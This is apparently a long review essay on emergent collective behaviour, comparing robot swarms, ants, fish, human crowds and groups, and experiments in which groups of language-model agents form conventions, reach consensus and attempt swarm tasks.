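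Simulated groups had up to 100,000 particles. When a randomly chosen 20 per cent of the particles stopped working, the groups still moved at 48 to 60 per cent of their normal speed. Larger groups were slower but more predictable, and pieces tended to break off groups of about 1,000 particles or more.

The group's movement is emergent in a strict sense, because no particle can travel on its own. The experiment removes active mobility but not passive mobility, since the particles push one another along. Particles bolted to the floor would still produce the wave, but would not get any closer to the lamp.

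The particles moved in very simple ways, but they timed their movements using information from the whole group. In the physical experiments, each one broadcast its light reading to all the others and used the readings it received to work out its position in the group. A central computer also sent a signal every few minutes to keep the particles in time. The signal did not tell them where to go. The researchers mention ways the particles could synchronise themselves, but they did not test any of them.

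### Robots that shake

The robots in another group have almost no control over their direction and do no digital computation. *Programming Active Cohesive Granular Matter with Mechanically Induced Phase Changes* (Li, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) starts from a mathematical model of particles on a triangular grid. A particle picks a neighbouring site at random and, if the site is empty, moves there with probability λ⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the number of neighbours it has now and λ sets the strength of attraction. If λ is 6, a particle with one neighbour makes such a move one time in 6, and a particle with three neighbours one time in 216.

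The researchers proved that when λ is greater than 5.66, a large enough group is almost certain to spend its time in a dense cluster. When λ is between 0.98 and 1.02, the group is almost certain to be dispersed. Any λ above 1 represents attraction, so a weak attraction is not enough to gather the group. Simulations suggest that the change from one state to the other is abrupt.

Their robots, called BOBbots, carry out the rule with hardware. A vibrating motor shakes each robot on a set of brushes, which drives it in rough circles. Loose magnets in its shell always turn to attract its neighbours. The more neighbours a robot has, the harder the magnets hold it and the less likely it is to shake free, so its behaviour depends on how many it has, though it never counts them. Thirty robots stayed dispersed with weak magnets and gathered with magnets about four times as strong.

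Gathering also let the robots push a 60-gram box farther. In 12 minutes, clustered robots moved it a median of 7.9 cm, compared with 0.9 cm for dispersed ones. In simulations, strongly attracted robots pushed the box to the edge of the arena in 76 of 100 runs, and weakly attracted robots did so in 7. In all 24 runs where the strongly attracted robots failed, the cluster formed elsewhere and never touched the box. Temporarily switching off the attraction, so that the cluster could dissolve and form again, raised the success rate.

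Faster robots formed smaller clusters at a given magnet strength, because they broke free more easily. To improve gathering, the researchers therefore fitted ten weakly magnetic robots with a sensor that cut the motor's speed by 70 per cent when other robots squeezed it. The robots in the middle of a crowd then slowed down, and the average robot had more neighbours. Making each robot slightly more capable strengthened the collective pattern, as it had with the robots that could tell objects from one another.

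Robots that reached the arena wall tended to follow it or collect in corners, so clusters formed where the rule alone would not have produced them. The researchers blew air inwards from the edges of the arena to keep the robots away. Without this, a study could easily have attributed clusters caused by the corners to the robots themselves.

### Shapes that Kilobots grow

Kilobots are coin-sized robots that move on vibrating legs and exchange infrared messages with nearby robots. They can estimate a neighbour's distance but not its direction. In *Morphogenesis in Robot Swarms* (Slavkov, Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues, 2018), 300 Kilobots grew shapes using a mechanism that biologists have found in developing embryos.

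Each robot stores two numbers, which represent the amounts of two imaginary chemicals. The activator promotes the production of both chemicals, and the inhibitor suppresses the activator. The robots send these numbers to their neighbours, and each robot adjusts its own as if the chemicals were spreading through the swarm. The range is 10 cm, according to CWI, the Dutch research institute where one of the team worked. If the inhibitor spreads faster than the activator, any small surplus of activator grows where it is but suppresses the activator around it. This produces a pattern of separate spots, which the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1952.

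A robot with little activator on the edge of the swarm then starts to move. It follows the edge and stops when it comes close to a spot, so robots pile up around the spots and form arms. The spots adjust as the swarm changes shape. In all nine experiments that began with a disc of robots, the swarm grew protrusions. Five of the swarms had fourfold symmetry. Complete runs took three and a half hours on average.

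The spots appear before any robot moves, so they need communication between neighbours but not mobility, while the arms need both. The rule also works only with some patterns. When the researchers tried stripes in simulation, too many robots on the edge had high levels of activator and stayed where they were.

In an earlier and larger experiment with the same kind of robot, Rubenstein and colleagues (2014) had 1,024 Kilobots arrange themselves into shapes such as a starfish, using only messages between neighbours. But every robot held an image of the finished shape and worked out its own position from a coordinate system the swarm built. Slavkov and colleagues regard such shapes as not fully emergent, which fits De Wolf and Holvoet's definition. The hardware was equally limited in both experiments, but the robots had different information about the outcome.

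### Drones with computers on board

Flying robots need more equipment than a Kilobot to stay in the air. Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized Flocking of Autonomous Drones in Confined Environments*, flew 30 drones outdoors without a leader or central controller. Each drone found its position by satellite, broadcast its position and velocity by radio, and calculated its next movement. The rules resemble Reynolds's. Each drone keeps away from drones that are too close, matches the velocity of the others, and stays inside the permitted area.

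Rules that work for boids can fail for drones, which receive messages late and cannot brake instantly. The researchers therefore built delays and limits on acceleration into their model. The model had too many settings to tune by hand, so they used an evolutionary search in simulation to choose the values. The real drones then flocked and avoided obstacles together.

Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Swarm of Micro Flying Robots in the Wild*, gave each drone much more to do. Ten palm-sized drones flew through a bamboo forest without satellite positioning or other outside equipment. Each used its own camera and computer to map the trees, estimate its position and plan a path in a few milliseconds. The drones shared their planned paths to avoid one another.

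Drones that plan several seconds of flight are individually far more capable than an e-puck with a one-bit sensor. They still coordinate without a leader, so leaderless coordination does not require simple robots. The flights do not show that the extra capability made the groups more orderly, because no one flew the same drones through the same forest without the planning. A flock of thirty drones is also much too small to test for long-range order.

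More capacity can also be a disadvantage, at least in communication. In *When Less Is More*, Talamali and colleagues (2021) programmed 50 Kilobots to agree on the best of several options in their arena while the options changed. The robots formed their opinions mostly by copying a neighbour. Swarms with a short communication range switched to a newly available better option more successfully than swarms with a longer range. Reducing the density of the robots also helped, because it too left each robot with fewer contacts.

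When a better option appears, only the few robots nearby discover it. If every robot can hear the whole swarm, those few are outnumbered by robots that still hold the old opinion, and soon copy it again. If messages travel only a short way, the few can convince one another first, and the new opinion can spread from there. The e-pucks that gather need a sensor that reaches across much of the arena, while these Kilobots do better with short-range messages, so neither result supports a general rule about range. The Kilobots also give equal weight to every opinion they hear. Giving more weight to recent discoveries might let them keep the benefit of a long range without new opinions being outnumbered.

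### The dispute over more capable swarm robots

As of June 2025, no one had reported a commercial or industrial use of a robot swarm. Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025), in *Towards applied swarm robotics*, attribute this to poor hardware and a narrow idea of what a swarm is, and think each makes the other worse.

A robot swarm is usually defined as many self-organising robots that rely on local sensing and communication. Kegeleirs and Birattari accept that these principles have helped the field, but object that researchers treat them as requirements and simplify their experiments until the robots qualify as a swarm. Aggregation is popular partly because very limited robots can do it, but gathering in one place has few uses. Foraging would be more useful, but in most experiments the robots do not carry anything.

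Results from very simple robots may not transfer to better ones either. The paper notes that a random-walk setting that suits Kilobots performs badly on e-pucks. Software that works on one kind of robot can fail on another, just as software developed in simulation can fail on a real robot. The paper calls this problem the deployment gap. If so, years of work on minimal robots may have little bearing on the machines that a warehouse or a rescue team would buy.

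Kegeleirs and Birattari want swarm robots with good cameras, reliable communication and the ability to build maps. They write that the image of the swarm robot as a nearly useless individual "is now becoming a liability". They would also let swarms follow a leader or use central components where these help. They want to extend the idea of a swarm to stationary systems, such as solar panels that organise themselves to collect more energy, and to adapt the surroundings to the swarm in places such as warehouses.

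The proposal departs less from tradition than it sounds, because sophisticated robots can already meet Şahin's criterion and stationary ones can meet the definitions of emergence. Using leaders is a more serious departure, since order that follows a leader's plan is not emergent in De Wolf and Holvoet's sense. Kegeleirs and Birattari are mainly concerned with what makes a swarm worth buying, which is a separate question from what makes its behaviour emergent.

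Kegeleirs and Birattari's diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on a survey of the field, and they cite no trial in which capable and simple swarms did the same job. They also list other obstacles, including drone regulation, public distrust and the difficulty of verifying how a swarm will behave, any of which could keep swarms out of industry even if the robots improved. More capable robots might also be harder to design for. Kegeleirs and Birattari say it is unclear whether artificial evolution could produce good behaviours for them.

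The strongest reason for making robots very simple is that one small enough to travel through a blood vessel has no room for a camera or much of a processor. The two authors set this reason aside because they write about machines between a centimetre and a few metres in size. Gauci and colleagues and both of the teams led by researchers named Li give such tiny machines as a reason for their work, but all three teams built robots several centimetres across or larger. Li, Batra and colleagues expect that making microscopic particles stick to one another consistently will also be difficult, and no one has yet designed a line-of-sight sensor for a microscopic robot.

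## Experiments with animals and people

Experimenters cannot delete an ant's or a person's memory and leave everything else intact, as an engineer can with a robot. Instead, they compare species, vary the size of the group or restrict how its members communicate. They also need one of the few tasks that an individual and a large group can both attempt.

### One puzzle for ants and people

Ants and people both cooperate to carry objects too big for one individual. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, gave both species a "piano movers" puzzle, in which the solver has to manoeuvre an awkward object through a tight space. They had to move a T-shaped object through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The T fits through only after an indirect series of moves, and the obvious first move, pushing its long end into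 the first slit, does not work.

The researchers built the puzzle in several sizes with the same proportions. Longhorn crazy ants, about 3 mm long, worked alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024). The ants mistook the T for food and hauled it towards their nest. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine and in a group of 26, and held the T by handles that measured how hard each person pulled. Some human groups were not allowed to speak or gesture, and wore surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their faces.

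Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, gives approximate success rates from the paper:

| Solvers | Measure | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One ant | Solved it eventually | Very few |
| About 7 ants | Solved it eventually | About half |
| About 80 ants | Solved it eventually | All |
| One person | Solved it in under 13 attempts | About 60% |
| Silent groups of people | Solved it in under 13 attempts | About 17% |
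| Talking groups of people | Solved it in under 13 attempts | About 75% |

The table uses different measures for ants and people, so it does not show that 80 ants outdid one person. On average people did better than ants, and only the best ant groups beat the worst human groups. The subheading of the magazine article *The Collective Power of Ants* (Nautilus, 2025), "A group of ants beats a group of humans at problem solving", is true only of those groups.

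### A memory held in the motion of the load

Dreyer and colleagues explain the ants' improvement with a rule they could follow without understanding the puzzle. An ant that has just gripped the load pulls towards the nest. After about ten seconds she starts to pull in the direction the load is moving at her grip point, and she does this more strongly in a larger group. Simulated ants that followed this rule performed much like real ones.

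A newly arrived ant that pulls against the direction of travel may well make the load swerve in a group of seven, where it is about a seventh of the pullers. In a group of 80 it hardly affects the load, and the other ants feel the load still moving and keep pulling the same way. When a large group's load hits a wall, it therefore slides along the wall until it reaches an opening, much as a person can get through many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall. Occasionally the load drifts away and hits the wall somewhere else, which stops it from circling for ever. A small group's load wanders almost at random and gets stuck in dead ends.

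The researchers call this persistence a short-term memory. The load's motion, not any ant's memory, stores the group's direction, and every ant can feel that motion. The ants also communicate almost entirely through the load, since scent is practically useless in this puzzle.

A very steady group is hard to redirect. In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size*, researchers fixed the load to a hinge and had a small robot pull on it with about the force of one ant. Reversing the load took the force of two or three ants. Groups responded most strongly at an intermediate size, where their motion is between disorderly and orderly. Steadiness helps in the T puzzle, but a puzzle that required frequent changes of direction might favour smaller groups.

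### Why silent groups of people did worse

The force meters showed that silent groups of people behaved rather like ants. A few people pulled first, and the load moved in the direction of their combined pull, in effect a majority vote. The others then quickly pulled the same way.

The vote tended to go to the most obvious move, which is a mistake in this puzzle. One reason is that a person at one corner of a large T cannot see the whole maze. Dreyer and colleagues also suggest that people gave up their own opinion for the one they expected the others to hold. Thomas Schelling described this way of coordinating in 1960, and used the term "focal point" for an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. A focal point helps strangers meet in a city when they have not agreed on a place, but when the obvious option is wrong, people may choose it together even though each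 of them sees that it is wrong.

Dropping a good idea for the sake of agreement takes some intelligence. An ant cannot make this mistake because it cannot guess what other ants expect.

Groups that could talk needed slightly fewer attempts than individuals, but they spent tens of seconds in discussion before they moved anything. The discussion gave people time to argue for less obvious moves. According to the laboratory's summary, *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, these groups performed about as well as their average member and worse than their best. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that such groups informally follow a leader but are poor at picking a competent one.

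### What the comparison can show

Dreyer and colleagues conclude that simple minds benefit easily from working in larger groups, while complex brains need extensive communication to cooperate well. This conclusion is about how much agents gain from a group, and the force-meter readings show that people also behave collectively. In the silent groups, nobody appointed the people who pulled first or counted votes, so the groups' decision was as emergent as the ants' memory.

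How much a group helps also depends on how well individuals do alone. Single ants nearly always failed, so a group could do much better, but most single people succeeded, so even a perfect group could add little.

Cognition is only one of many differences between the species. The ants in a colony are sisters with common interests, and they normally coordinate by pulling on a shared load. The people were volunteers, and the masks and the ban on speech took away their usual means of cooperating. People also tend to put in less effort as a team grows, which psychologists call the Ringelmann effect, and Popular Science's *Ants are better at teamwork than humans* reports that weaver ants do not. A comparison of two species that differ in several ways cannot establish that the ants benefited because of their simplicity.

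The comparison between talking and silent people is much cleaner, because the species and the puzzle stay the same. It shows that silence made performance worse, at least for individuals who form their own plans. A further test would have silent people follow the ants' rule, pulling towards the exit for ten seconds and then going along with the load. If larger groups did better, the rule would be responsible, however clever the people following it. None of the five conditions tested this.

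The benefit of larger groups to ants also depends on the maze. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, ran a later experiment with puzzles of varying difficulty, keeping the weight per ant constant so that larger groups had no advantage in strength. Paul (2026), in *Unlike humans, ants work better in larger groups*, reports that groups of nearly every size managed the easy mazes, while larger groups did far better on the hard ones. The team also compared the ants with a simulated object moved by gravity and random jolts. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Большие группы муравьев справляются со сложными задачами лучше компьютерной модели* (2026), this object did as well as the ants in simple mazes and worse in harder ones. The researchers also had to tune it separately for different mazes, whereas the ants coped with all of them using the same behaviour. Feinerman has said it is still unclear whether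 this flexibility comes from the individual ants' brains or from unexplored properties of the group.

### Ants in a field of cubes

Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues (2020), in *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, varied the environment more systematically. They scattered 0.8 cm cubes at random over a 70 by 50 cm board and gave longhorn crazy ants a silicone ring, 1 cm in radius, that smelled of cat food. The ants had eight minutes to carry the ring across the board towards their nest. With no cubes, they took less than a minute and a half.

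A single ant can walk through the gaps between the cubes and may not notice that they form a barrier. The cubes block only the ring that the ants carry as a group, which does not fit through the gaps, and the ants carrying it cannot see the way round.

The researchers measured difficulty by coverage, the share of the board that the centre of the ring could not reach. At about 60 per cent coverage, the open areas split into disconnected parts and few mazes have a solution. The ants solved mazes with up to 55 per cent coverage, which took 300 cubes.

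For comparison, Gelblum and colleagues simulated a ring that falls through pegs like a pinball, with a steady pull towards the nest and random jolts. They adjusted the simulation to match how the ants' load moved on an empty board.

- Among sparse cubes the pinball did about as well as the ants, since both simply rolled round single cubes.
- At intermediate coverage, where cubes joined up into traps, the ants did better, and their lead widened as the researchers added cubes.
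- In very dense mazes both did badly.

The ants' collective ability therefore made a difference only in a band of environments between the easy and the impossible.

Ants that were not carrying anything provided the advantage. When the ring got stuck, they spread out up to about 10 cm around it. An ant that found a way past could come back, take hold of the ring and steer the whole group for up to 10 cm. When the researchers blocked the detours that single ants used to enter a trap, the group explored much less of the trap.

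To check this explanation, they gave the simulated ring new abilities. Adding noise when it got stuck, or sending it in a new random direction, did not make it perform as well as the ants. Letting it pick an escape route within 10 cm almost did. A shorter range made it perform worse and a longer one made no difference, because about 94 per cent of traps in the mazes that the ants could solve were smaller than 10 cm.

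Gelblum and colleagues also proved why such a short range is enough over much longer distances. In a random maze that is open enough to cross, large obstacles are exponentially rarer than small ones. Suppose the chance of an obstacle halves with each extra centimetre of size. Along a route with 1,000 possible places for an obstacle, we should expect about 1,000/2¹⁰, or roughly one, as large as 10 cm. Along a route with a million places, we should expect roughly one as large as 20 cm. The range a group needs thus grows only with the logarithm of the distance. Longhorn crazy ants forage over about 10 metres, or 1,000 steps of a centimetre, so the rough prediction is 10 cm, close to what the researchers measured. They stress that these numbers are not precise and that the ants may not be tuned to such mazes. The argument also assumes that obstacles are placed at random, so it does not cover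 a long wall that someone builds deliberately.

The group's success depends on individual knowledge as well as simple rules. In CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, Feinerman explains that following the load's motion carries it over small obstacles but would leave it stuck in dead ends, and that ants free it by using their own knowledge of the way home. Ants can also alter the environment. In the experiments in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, they had to remove most of the 70 to 75 beads filling a narrow corridor before they could get a large load through.

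*The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) describes how shoals of golden shiners, a small fish, find the dark water they prefer. Each fish senses only the light where it is, and swims faster where the water is brighter. Fish on the bright side of a shoal therefore outpace those on the dark side, and because the fish stay close together, the whole shoal turns towards the dark, as a cart does when the wheels on one side roll faster. This collective sensing depends on mobility, because the fish respond to light only by changing speed.

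### Jams and lanes made by people

Drivers and pedestrians are highly capable agents that produce emergent patterns every day. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 drivers to follow one another round a circular track 230 metres long at about 30 km/h. The track had no junctions, traffic lights or narrow stretches. For a while the cars moved smoothly, about 10 metres apart from front to front. Then small differences in speed grew until several cars had to stop. The jam travelled backwards round the ring at about 20 km/h, as motorway jams do.

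The standard explanation is that drivers respond late. In a model that Masako Bando and colleagues published in 1995, each driver has a preferred speed that rises with the gap to the car in front, and takes a time τ to adjust to it. When drivers try to stay *T* seconds behind the car ahead, smooth traffic is stable only if τ is less than half of *T*, so drivers who keep a one-second gap must adjust within half a second. If they are slower, each one brakes slightly harder than the driver ahead, and a small disturbance grows as it passes back along the line.

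Density also affects whether jams form. Shin-ichi Tadaki and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger indoor track in 2013 and varied the number of cars. Jams formed at high density and traffic flowed freely at low density. There were signs that, at densities in between, smooth flow could last for a time before breaking down.

The model's driver is about as simple as a boid, but the people in the cars were not. They could have talked, agreed on a steady speed or left larger gaps, but the experiment asked them only to follow safely, which required few of their abilities. Raphael Stern and colleagues (2018) put a computer-controlled car among about 20 ordinary ones on a ring. By smoothing out its own speed, it damped the waves for everybody behind it. A single agent with more foresight can therefore suppress an emergent pattern.

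When two crowds walk towards each other, small adjustments by individual pedestrians sort them into lanes. People step aside to avoid a head-on meeting, and someone who ends up behind a person going the same way has fewer people to avoid and tends to stay there. The surroundings help shape the lanes. In experiments with human crowds, Karol Bacik and colleagues showed in 2023 that lanes tilt when people follow a rule about which side to pass on, and curve when people head for a narrow gate.

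In 2021 Hisashi Murakami and colleagues tested how distraction affects lane formation. Two groups of 27 people walked towards each other along a corridor, and in some trials three people in one group did sums on a mobile phone as they walked. Lanes took longer to form when those three were at the front of their group. People without phones also had more trouble avoiding others, because two people avoiding each other must each anticipate what the other will do. Distracting a few people therefore slowed lane formation, which is the opposite of what we would expect if lanes depended on people acting simply. A model of people as particles that repel one another can reproduce lanes, so simple agents are sufficient, but the people in the corridor also relied on anticipation.

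### The dispute over group intelligence

Psychologists have similarly asked whether clever people make a clever group when they solve problems together. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, as individuals do on intelligence tests, and the researchers called the common factor collective intelligence.

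A group's score on this factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of its members (about 0.15) and with that of its cleverest member (0.19). Average intelligence accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in scores, which is the square of its correlation. Groups scored higher if members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, if they took turns evenly in conversation, and if they included more women.

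Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) got almost the opposite result in three studies with 312 people. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and for all of them in a statistical model that separated underlying ability from measurement error. They found no support for the effects of turn-taking or the number of women.

Some of the gap may come from measurement error, because correlations between imperfect tests understate the link between the abilities they measure. Correcting for this would not raise 2 per cent to 80, however. Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) responded by pooling data from 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' skill did.

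This is by far the largest body of data, but it does not settle the matter, partly because Woolley and another member of the 2010 team helped pool it. "How a group works together" may also partly reflect the members' ability, since capable people may be better at dividing up work. The researchers did not manipulate people's intelligence, so all three results are correlations.

The two sides disagree about how much members' intelligence helps a group. If the claim about simple agents extended to people solving problems by talking, groups of less intelligent people should do better, but neither side found that they do.

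### Larger colonies and simpler workers

Ants come in thousands of species, with colonies of a few dozen to millions of workers, so biologists can study whether workers are simpler in colonies that do more. Carl Anderson and Daniel McShea argued in 2001 that they should be, because a worker in a small colony has to do most jobs herself, while one in a large colony can specialise. They compared specialised workers to the cells of an animal's body, which have lost abilities that a free-living single cell needs.

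Recruitment to food fits this idea. In tandem running, one ant leads another to a site, and the leader must first memorize landmarks along the way. According to *Comparing simulation and physical kilobots performance in two ant-inspired foraging behaviours*, this method occurs mainly in smaller colonies, and in large ones it is more efficient to recruit many ants at once with scent. A scent trail marks the route, so the ants don't have to remember it, but enough ants must keep renewing the trail.

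Arthur Matte and colleagues (2025) used three-dimensional X-ray scans of more than 500 ant species to measure how much of a worker's body is cuticle, the hard outer layer that protects it and uses up scarce nutrients. The share ranged from about 6 to 35 per cent of body volume, and species with less cuticle tended to have larger colonies. The researchers infer that some lineages used fewer resources on each worker and so could produce more of them.

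A worker that takes few resources to produce is not necessarily simple, because a thin cuticle does not limit what an ant can learn or how many jobs she can do. The evidence from brains is mixed. Frances Kamhi and colleagues (2016) compared weaver ants, which have large and highly organised colonies, with a species of *Formica* that has more basic societies. The weaver ants had larger brains, with more of the tissue that handles complex information, although that tissue used less energy. The difference in size is the opposite of what Anderson and McShea predicted, but the study compared only two species.

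Comparisons of this kind do not show what causes what. Workers that take fewer resources to produce may make large colonies possible, large colonies may reduce each worker's need for armour, or a change of diet may encourage both. Related species also inherit traits from common ancestors, so 500 species are not 500 independent tests. Researchers can correct for that with a family tree, but the result is still a correlation.

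In 2001, Madeleine Beekman, David Sumpter and Francis Ratnieks varied colony size in Pharaoh's ants, which forage along scent trails. Large colonies formed organised trails and small ones foraged in a disorderly way. Colonies of intermediate size could do either, depending on how they had started. The workers were all the same species, so the difference came from how many ants there were to renew a trail before it evaporated.

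## Groups of language-model agents in experiments and in open use

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict how a text continues. Software turns the model into an agent by sending it instructions and a description of its situation, and carrying out its reply. The model stays the same between replies, so the agent can use earlier events only if the software includes them in the next message to the model.

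Language-model agents test two of the supposed prerequisites at once, simplicity and mobility. Each agent is far more capable than an ant or an e-puck, because it can follow written rules, argue and plan. The agents have no bodies, and they have no position unless an experimenter puts them on a simulated grid. Whoever runs the software decides which agents communicate.

### Conventions without a leader

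A convention is an arbitrary habit that a group shares, such as greeting people with a handshake. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether groups of agents develop a convention when none of them is trying to.

Their game has 24 agents. The software repeatedly picks two at random, and each chooses from the same ten letters, listed in a freshly shuffled order. Both gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent receives a message containing the rules and a record of its last five meetings, including its partners' choices. The message does not mention a wider group, and agents earn nothing for agreement beyond the current pair.

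Groups built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, with a round scaled to the size of the group. Groups built on the older Llama 2 also settled on one letter but took longer. Groups of 200 needed a similar number of rounds, and groups choosing among 26 letters also reached agreement.

The agents behaved simply. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents built on Llama 3.1 kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a match in their first meeting, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. Agreement grows along a similar curve in a much older model, whose simulated agents only store names they have come across. Simple agents are therefore enough to form a convention, though more capable agents can form one too.

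No agent had a plan for the group, so the convention is emergent even under De Wolf and Holvoet's stricter definition. The agents never moved, but random pairing kept giving them new partners, as flight does for the birds in a population protocol. The experiment therefore had the mixing that mobility usually provides.

Groups settled on some letters far more often than others. Individual preference explains part of this, since groups that could choose from the whole alphabet always settled on A, which single agents overwhelmingly chose first. But groups also developed preferences that their members did not start with. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M over Q 50.8 per cent of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. By their third meeting they chose M 56 per cent of the time, and groups tended to settle on M.

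The preference arose from the way agents responded to mixed histories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Matches on M then made M more likely in later meetings. The group therefore enlarged a small asymmetry that a test of one agent without a history would miss.

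Ashery and colleagues also took groups that had settled on one letter and added committed agents, which always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

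### How large a group can agree

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, looked for the group size at which agreement breaks down. Each agent holds one of two meaningless opinions, split evenly at the start. At each step, one agent receives a list of all the other agents and their opinions, with no record of earlier steps, and states its own. With 50 agents, groups built on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while groups built on the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

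For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, one formula describes the chance that an agent chooses the first opinion:

*P* = ½ × (1 + tanh(β*m*))

Here *m* is the first opinion's lead, as a share of the group, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 50 agents are split 30 to 20, *m* is 0.2. An agent with a β of 1 then chooses the majority opinion 60 per cent of the time, and one with a β of 3 does so 77 per cent of the time.

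Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet. If β is below 1, random choices wipe out any majority. Complete agreement needs a larger β, because an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β) even when everyone else agrees. A group of *N* therefore produces about *N* × e^(−2β) dissenters each time all its members have had a turn. This number is less than one only if β is greater than half the natural logarithm of *N*, which means a β above about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

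Larger groups need a stronger majority force, but in most models the force weakened as the group grew. The critical group size, at which the force becomes too weak, was about 30 for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. The critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit for informal human groups at about 200.

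More individual capacity therefore allowed larger groups to agree, which only requires each agent to join the majority. Too much memory, by contrast, hurt the steering groups of Manrique and colleagues, which did best when some agents opposed the others. The agents in the agreement experiment also received everyone's opinion, so their rule was global rather than local.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) retested the result and attributes the critical size to perception. Agents followed a three-to-one majority at every group size and had trouble only with narrow majorities in long lists. However, De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference between models, or between short and long lists, in simple counting tasks. They linked the weakening force to the social framing of the question. Giving agents the two totals instead of a list would help decide between these explanations.

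Agreement is less reliable when agents have to settle on a number. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran hundreds of simulations in which every agent could message every other and none preferred a particular number. Groups often failed to agree even without saboteurs, and larger groups failed more often. Groups that failed usually stalled or ran out of time, and seldom settled on a corrupted value. Evidently, agents that can follow a visible majority cannot always finish a negotiation.

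### Swarm tasks with a narrow view

*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SwarmBench, which tests language models under the conditions of a swarm. It puts agents on a grid where each one sees only the 5 by 5 squares around it, has a record of its last five views, and can broadcast short anonymous messages to others nearby. The agents have to corner a faster prey, switch a signal on and off in unison, carry food to a nest, move as a flock, or push a large object out of the way.

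Thirteen models attempted each task five times without task-specific training. They generally scored highest on flocking. Only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored above zero at pushing an irregular object, and no model was best at every task. Typical failures included agents crowding into one spot until none could move, and losing track of the nest once it had dropped out of the record.

Agents with a view of 5 by 5 squares generally did better than those with 3 by 3, but a 7 by 7 view added little and slightly worsened pushing. Bejjani and colleagues found a similar plateau among evolved foragers. The best group size also depended on the task. Sixteen agents pushed better than eight, but extra foragers got in one another's way, much as extra robots did when Beckers and colleagues had them collect pucks.

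In several tasks, the messages predicted an agent's next action better than its own view did, but their content was only weakly related to whether the group succeeded. How the agents moved and pushed together predicted success better. Much of the successful coordination therefore seems to have come from agents responding to one another's positions, as in a flock.

SwarmBench establishes that general language ability does not automatically make a model a good swarm member. It compares language models only with one another, so it does not show that simpler agents would do better. A comparison with insects or robots would be uneven in any case, because evolution or an engineer's search has usually tuned their rules to the task.

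A high group score can also come from using more computation. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing a group's performance by that of the best single agent with the same computing budget. If four agents together solve 60 problems and one agent with their combined budget solves 66, the ratio is about 0.91, and cooperation did not help. The ratio measures the benefit of cooperation, so a group could score below 1 and still show an emergent pattern such as a traffic jam.

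### Seven small models and a scarce resource

Johnson, the physicist who modelled the steering larva, returned to the crowded-bar problem in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026). Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a resource, such as a charging slot, that can serve only *C* of them at a time. If more than *C* request it, the system overloads. An agent scores +1 if it requests a unit and the system does not overload, or if it holds back and the system overloads. Otherwise it scores −1.

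The agents use six very small language models, with GPT-2 appearing twice. Each round, a model receives the recent numbers of requests as a string such as "3,1,2,4," and predicts the next digit. Outside code, which knows *C*, adds up the probabilities that the model gives to the digits from 0 to *C*. The sum is the model's estimate that there will be room. A number *p* between 0 and 1 then sets how far the agent follows this estimate:

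chance of requesting = *p* × estimate + (1 − *p*) × (1 − estimate)

If the estimate is 0.7, an agent with a *p* of 1 requests 70 per cent of the time and one with a *p* of 0 requests 30 per cent of the time. An agent with a *p* of 0.5 requests half the time whatever its model predicts.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Does *p* adapt? | Tribes? |
|---|---|---|---|
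| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

Levels 3 to 5 ran for 500 rounds in each of 20 repetitions at every capacity *C* from 1 to 6. When the resource was scarce, level 1 overloaded it least and level 2 most. When it was plentiful, levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded it and did best. The curves crossed where *C* was about half the number of agents, and they crossed at the same ratio in groups of 11 and 15.

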